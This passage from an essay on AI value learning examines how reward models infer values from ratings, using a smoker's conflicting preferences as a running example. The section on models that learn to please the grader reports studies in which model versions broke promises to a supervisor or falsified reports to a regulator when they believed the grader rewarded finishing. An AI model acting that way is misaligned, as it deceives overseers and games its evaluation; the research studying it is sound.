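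But physicists can say this about the lamp because they have a theory that explains why the two temperatures differ. Regnault's mercury thermometers also disagreed, but the bath they measured had a single temperature, and the glass caused the disagreement. Someone who says that the smoker's values are indeterminate has to show that her case is like the lamp rather than the thermometers. The disagreement between her words and her purchases can't show this, because it is equally compatible with both.

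If someone has no settled attitude to a choice, trivial changes in the question should push her answers in either direction, and she shouldn't regard her later answers as corrections of earlier ones. The woman choosing between tea and coffee may be like this. But a smoker who buys a packet most days and tells every interviewer that she wants to quit seems to have two settled attitudes that conflict. Whether there is a fact about which she values more, smoking or quitting, depends on what valuing is, and the measures can't settle that.

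Even if there is no fact about whether a smoker prefers to quit, people can still be wrong about her. It would be false to say that she doesn't care about her health, or that she definitely prefers to quit. Someone acting on her behalf may also create the preference they were looking for. A clinic and a tobacco company could each bring her to a settled view of smoking, and her choices, words and feelings might then all agree with whichever reached her first.

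## What value-learning projects assume and how they could be checked

Value-learning projects build AI systems that infer what people value and act on the result. Their designers have to decide what counts as evidence of a value and what counts as a mistake, but they often don't write these decisions down. Sometimes the decisions are only implicit in the formula that turns people's ratings into scores.

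### What researchers mean by "values"

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Andrew Smart and five colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They began with four influential papers, three of which have "human feedback" or "human preferences" in their titles. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four and sorted them by citation count. They dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and stopped at 94 partly because the work was slow. Two annotators read each paper and answered the same questions about it.

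A review of 94 papers found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Preferences were used as a proxy for values in 82 per cent, and 87 per cent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Nine in ten treated values as measurable, but about as many did not identify whose values were being measured. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated the AI's answers.

The sampling explains some of this. Training on human feedback means fitting a score to people's preferences and maximising it, so papers that cite the method's founding work will tend to do the same. The percentages describe a popular branch of the field up to 2024, and other branches may differ.

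The annotators also disagreed a good deal. Two annotators gave the same answer only 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats values as fixed or changing. They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, but two people who each answered "no" at random for 79 per cent of the papers would agree 67 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.22 for the question about definitions, 0.37 for utility maximisation and 0.47 for preferences. The reviewers put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70 per cent.

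The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The main finding is more reliable, because even if the annotators had wrongly put a quarter of all the papers in the "undefined" group, more than half of them would still belong there.

### A reward model trained on ratings

Most large language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* calls this the dominant technique for aligning them. Human raters compare answers to the same question, usually by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. A second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that fit these comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

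To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, also use to learn what groups of people value. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

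Raters split evenly between two answers with equal scores. They choose the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88 per cent of the time if it leads by two.

Like the noisily rational smoker, these raters make only random errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version that adds a number, β, for how reliable people are. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. But no value of β represents an error that pushes everyone the same way. The paper points out that many human errors are like this, including the effects of wording and people's tendency to misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

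In a hypothetical example, raters care only about accuracy but are swayed by length because long answers look thorough. They choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 73 times in 100, and the more accurate of two equally long answers 62 times in 100. The Bradley-Terry model converts these figures into a bonus of ln(73/27), or about 1 point, for length and ln(62/38), or about half a point, for accuracy.

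| Answer | What the raters value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Short, less accurate | 0 | 0 |
| Short, more accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long, less accurate | 0 | 1.0 |
| Long, more accurate | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A language model trained on the right-hand column will prefer a long answer to a short, more accurate one. As with the smoker's purchases, more data only make the estimate of this mistake more precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the length bonus runs from about 0.55 to 1.44 after 100 comparisons between equally accurate answers, and from 0.95 to 1.04 after 10,000.

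A developer who knows that length is a distraction can subtract the ratings bonus for long answers. But people who really value long answers would produce the same ratings, and in that case the developer should keep the bonus. Dung mentions a third possibility, that long and nuanced answers are more helpful than users rate them because they take time and concentration to read. If so, the developer should increase the bonus. The ratings fit all three views, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

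### More ratings of the same kind

The obvious test of a reward model, how well it predicts ratings it has not seen, favours the wrong model in the example. Raters choosing between a short, more accurate answer and a long, less accurate one pick the long one 62 per cent of the time. The reward model in the table predicts the long answer, so it is right in 62 per cent of these cases. A rival that had learned only what the raters value would predict the short answer and be right in 38 per cent.

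Like Google's test on new journeys, this is a good check on prediction but a weak one on values, because any consistent error by the raters will appear in both the old and new ratings.

Developers can also ask another language model to judge the answers, which is quicker and cheaper. Several of the 94 papers in the review did this, some with no human input. If the judge learned from the same ratings, it probably learned the same length bonus, so counting its approval would mean counting the same evidence twice. Having someone look up whether the answers are accurate would be a better check. That would expose the length bonus without relying on anyone's taste, but it works only for questions with answers to look up, which excludes the smoker's question about whether she should quit.

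### Models that learn to please the grader

The system being tested may also learn what the test rewards. During training, an automatic grader scores a language model's outputs. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the developers want behaves exactly like one that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

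Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

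Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

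They also tried the method on cases where they knew the right answer, much as Libby tried radiocarbon dating on old redwood. They trained one model to please its users, one to please the grader and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. The method could have failed this test, and an earlier version did. That version described only one party's wishes, and the models inferred that the others would agree. For example, a model trained to please the leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it.

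The results apply only to the kinds of task that Højmark and colleagues tried, and some feature of the documents could have favoured one party. But other models besides o3 have shown signs of this. Their paper cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

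A model like the late version of o3 would do well on an honesty test if it believed that the test rewarded honesty. Its high score would show that it understood the grader, but would be little evidence of how it would behave with nobody grading. Similarly, a value-learning system could win its raters' approval by learning what they approve of, without learning what they value. Researchers could test whether people also tailor their answers to whoever is asking. They could tell half of a group of smokers that the interviewer works for a clinic and the other half that he works for a tobacco company. If far more of the first group said they wanted to quit, at least some of them would be saying what they thought he wanted to hear.

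### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on raters by inventing users and choosing their values. It tests whether a language model that sees a user's choices learns her values or only the surface features that happen to go with them. For example, a patient may always choose doctors who explain her options carefully, and those doctors may all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has learned only the surface feature will keep sending her to family doctors, including ones who explain nothing.

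In each trial, a language model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user and then predicts her choice when the features are combined differently. In one trial, the user always prefers an AI agent that avoids harm and adapts to her over one that corrects its past errors and never adapts. The model then has to predict whether she would choose an agent that avoids harm but never adapts or one that corrects its errors and adapts. Its prediction shows whether it has followed the value (avoiding harm) or the style (adapting to her). The values came from Schwartz's list and from the duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross. Crowdworkers had rated the style features as shallow.

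On average, nine models followed the deeper value in 30 per cent of trials, and all nine did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Giving them forty examples helped no more than giving them five. Telling them to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

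It is less clear that the models were wrong. In the examples, avoiding harm and adapting always go together, so the choices don't show which one the user cares about. Ashkinaze and colleagues count the value as the right answer because they think of values as what people want to want and styles as what they merely want. Most of us would agree that avoiding harm matters more than a conversational style, but this is a normative assumption, and the models' predictions can't confirm it. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. If someone applied the design to the smoker and labelled her craving "shallow", that label would determine which prediction counted as right.

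The 33 per cent figure is better evidence of a fault, since the instructions told the models which kind of feature to follow. The models did well on a related task that named the user's value, so their trouble seems to have been working out which value was involved. People also picked the matching option 91 per cent of the time on that task, but they too were told the value, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do on the main test.

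### Inferring values from other values

An assistant that knows why someone wants something is less likely to confuse the thing they want with whatever usually comes with it. De Font-Reaulx uses the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An observer who assumes people do what they find rewarding may conclude that she likes being vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx thinks this misreads her, because she wants the vaccination only to avoid the flu. An ordinary utility function can record that she ranks being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but it can't record her reason.

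Knowing why Miriam wants a flu vaccination makes her values easier to test. Suppose that having the flu is worth −50 to her, that she thinks the vaccination will cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent, and that the injection itself is worth −1. Being vaccinated is then worth 50 × 0.06 − 1, or 2 points. If a doctor tells her that she is already immune, the total falls to −1, so she should decline. If she still wants the injection, this account of her values and beliefs is wrong, perhaps because she wants to reassure her mother or doesn't believe the doctor. People who disagreed about Miriam's values could agree on this test in advance.

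De Font-Reaulx would use such links, as he did with Macron's cousin and the scorpion, to predict how people feel about new kinds of catastrophe. This assumes that people's wants fit together as means and ends, and it needs correct values to start from. If a system wrongly infers that Miriam hates needles more than illness, it will make mistakes about dentists and blood tests too. The smoker's wants don't fit together as means and ends, so what a system infers about her will depend on whether it starts from her wish to stay healthy or from her daily purchase.

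### Choosing without knowing the true reward

Some researchers accept that the evidence will fit more than one account of what a person wants. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the evidence. Most methods pick one member of this set more or less arbitrarily and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option whose worst result, across all the reward functions in the set, is least bad.

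In their example, Alice puts different values on passing a ball, a square and a triangle while driving. The learner must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about her, such as comparisons between trips, leave every answer from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so they don't settle which way she would rather steer. The method reports the midpoint, 0.20, with a maximum error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function consistent with the evidence could give an error as large as 1.64.

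A friend of the smoker could use the same approach if he had a third option besides hiding her cigarettes or handing them over. His regret is again the reward he fails to get for her.

| What he does | Score if she wants to quit | Score if she wants to smoke | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the packet | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Hands it to her | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaves it where it is and mentions the clinic | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

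He should mention the clinic, and two people who disagree about her values could both accept this advice. It works because he considers only two accounts of her values. If he also had to allow for a smoker who hates reminders more than anything, mentioning the clinic could be as bad as the other options.

The method therefore depends on the true reward function being in the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli build the set from assumptions about people, for example that someone's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a known amount. If craving makes the smoker's behaviour fall short by more than that, her true reward function is outside the set and the guarantee fails. Without any such assumption, the set contains every reward function.

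### Stating the assumptions openly

Designers can't avoid normative assumptions, but they could at least publish them. Armstrong's research agenda, which followed his theorem with Mindermann, tries to do this in detail. He looks for people's preferences in the way they imagine and compare situations, as when someone avoids an alley for fear of a mugging. He calls these preferences partial because each compares situations in only one respect. Some are about the world, some about what kind of person one wants to be, and some about one's other preferences. He aims to combine them all into one utility function.

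The result depends heavily on the rules for combining desires. A smoker's desire for a cigarette might have a weight of 5, her wish to climb the stairs without wheezing a weight of 3, and her wish not to depend on anything a weight of 1. Smoking then outweighs quitting by 5 to 4. But she also wishes that she didn't want cigarettes. If the rules let this wish halve the weight of her desire for a cigarette, quitting outweighs smoking by 4 to 2.5, but if they let it remove only a tenth, smoking still outweighs quitting by 4.5 to 4.

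Armstrong would fix a starting procedure and let people's preferences about their preferences change it only in certain ways. Otherwise a preference for simple values could keep strengthening itself, because it is itself simple. He wants the result to be adequate rather than elegant, and to stay safe when designers make different choices. Researchers could test that last aim by running the procedure with many different rules. Every reasonable version would probably count avoiding lung cancer among a smoker's values, but the versions would differ on whether to count smoking tonight's cigarette.

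One reader of the agenda objected that a theory with quite different parts, such as Freud's, could be just as consistent, so consistency is no evidence that Armstrong's parts are the right ones. A second reader thought that once a designer has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, no further "actual preferences" exist to check the result against. If the second reader is right, the agenda defines a person's values instead of discovering them.

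Publishing the assumptions only moves the circularity, but it makes it easier to see what a result depends on. Dung discusses a similar idea, making research findings conditional. For example, "This method makes models more helpful" presupposes a view of helpfulness, but someone with a different view could test and accept the claim "If helpfulness is what these raters reward, this method makes models more helpful." Dung notes that philosophers dispute whether scientists can always do this. He also finds that researchers rarely try. Among the experimental alignment studies he uses as examples, no abstract labels an assumption as ethical or normative.

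### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against using preferences as the target, because a person's preferences change over time, differ between situations, and often come from reasons that a score leaves out. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as being a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these norms.

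*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses how a rater comparing answers judges whether each one is good as an answer, which may have little to do with what she or the eventual user wants. A rater who smokes might mark down an answer that recommends a brand of cigarettes because she thinks a good assistant wouldn't give it, and then buy that brand herself.

Many standards in ordinary professions can be checked without first settling what the client values. A pharmacist who sells the smoker nicotine patches should explain how to use them, mention any risks and keep her purchase private. He can do this well without deciding whether she really wants to quit. People who disagree about her values may still agree about what a good pharmacist does, and they can check whether this one does it.

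Role-based norms therefore avoid the circularity for much of what an assistant does, because nobody needs a full theory of the user's values. The circularity returns when a norm refers to those values. A good assistant should presumably help people get what they want, but if the smoker asks it to order cigarettes an hour after asking it to help her quit, that norm doesn't determine which request to honour. The negotiators could add a rule that the latest request counts, or the calmest one, but they would then be deciding what she really wants.

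### Written principles

Developers can also write down the principles they want a system to follow, as in Constitutional AI. Outsiders can then check whether the system obeys them, though obedience doesn't support the principles themselves. This check works only if people understand the words in the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a way to measure this agreement. They ask people to compare options by how well each fits a given value, then look for one set of scores that matches everyone's comparisons. They call the average share of comparisons that the scores match "coherence", and low coherence would count against the assumption that people share an understanding of the value. Most people would probably agree that a day without cigarettes is healthier than a day with twenty. They might disagree about which day is freer, because one person thinks of freedom from addiction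 and another of freedom to do as one likes. A principle that told an AI system to protect the smoker's freedom would hide this disagreement.

Even high coherence would not settle which values belong on the list. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a fixed set of labels and assume that values mainly guide behaviour. They tested their method in two simulations, of firefighters and of drivers choosing routes. A simulated driver can be guided by her values because someone programmed her that way, but people disagree about whether the smoker is guided by hers.

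### Fair procedures and later correction

People who can't agree on principles might still agree on how to choose them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour negotiation between those affected, and Dung wants public scrutiny and a larger role for researchers without strong commercial interests. Moral Graph Elicitation is also a procedure for choosing principles, based on what people value now, as is coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what they might come to want.

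Using a procedure to settle a question about values moves the circularity to the question of what makes the procedure fair. This can be progress, because opponents often agree more easily on what is fair. A smoker and a health campaigner might both accept a randomly chosen jury's decision on what an assistant should say about cigarettes. The assistant's developers would then have a good reason to follow the verdict, but it wouldn't be evidence of what any particular smoker values. Someone would also have to decide who may take part, including whether to admit tobacco companies, which have a stake in the outcome.

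Any answer the procedure produces will need revising. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that the usual methods fix their evidence when developers collect the ratings, so a system keeps following old ratings while its users and the world change. Developers could catch changes in taste by gathering new ratings every year, but raters who overrate long answers this year will probably do so next year, and a model that has learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly will keep scoring well. To catch such errors, developers would need complaints and results from outside the system, such as whether people who took its advice were glad a year later.

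Leaving the correction to the user again raises the question of whether to ask the smoker when she is calm or when she is craving. If an app locks away her cigarettes and changes to its rules take effect only the next morning, whoever set that delay has already favoured what she wants when calm.
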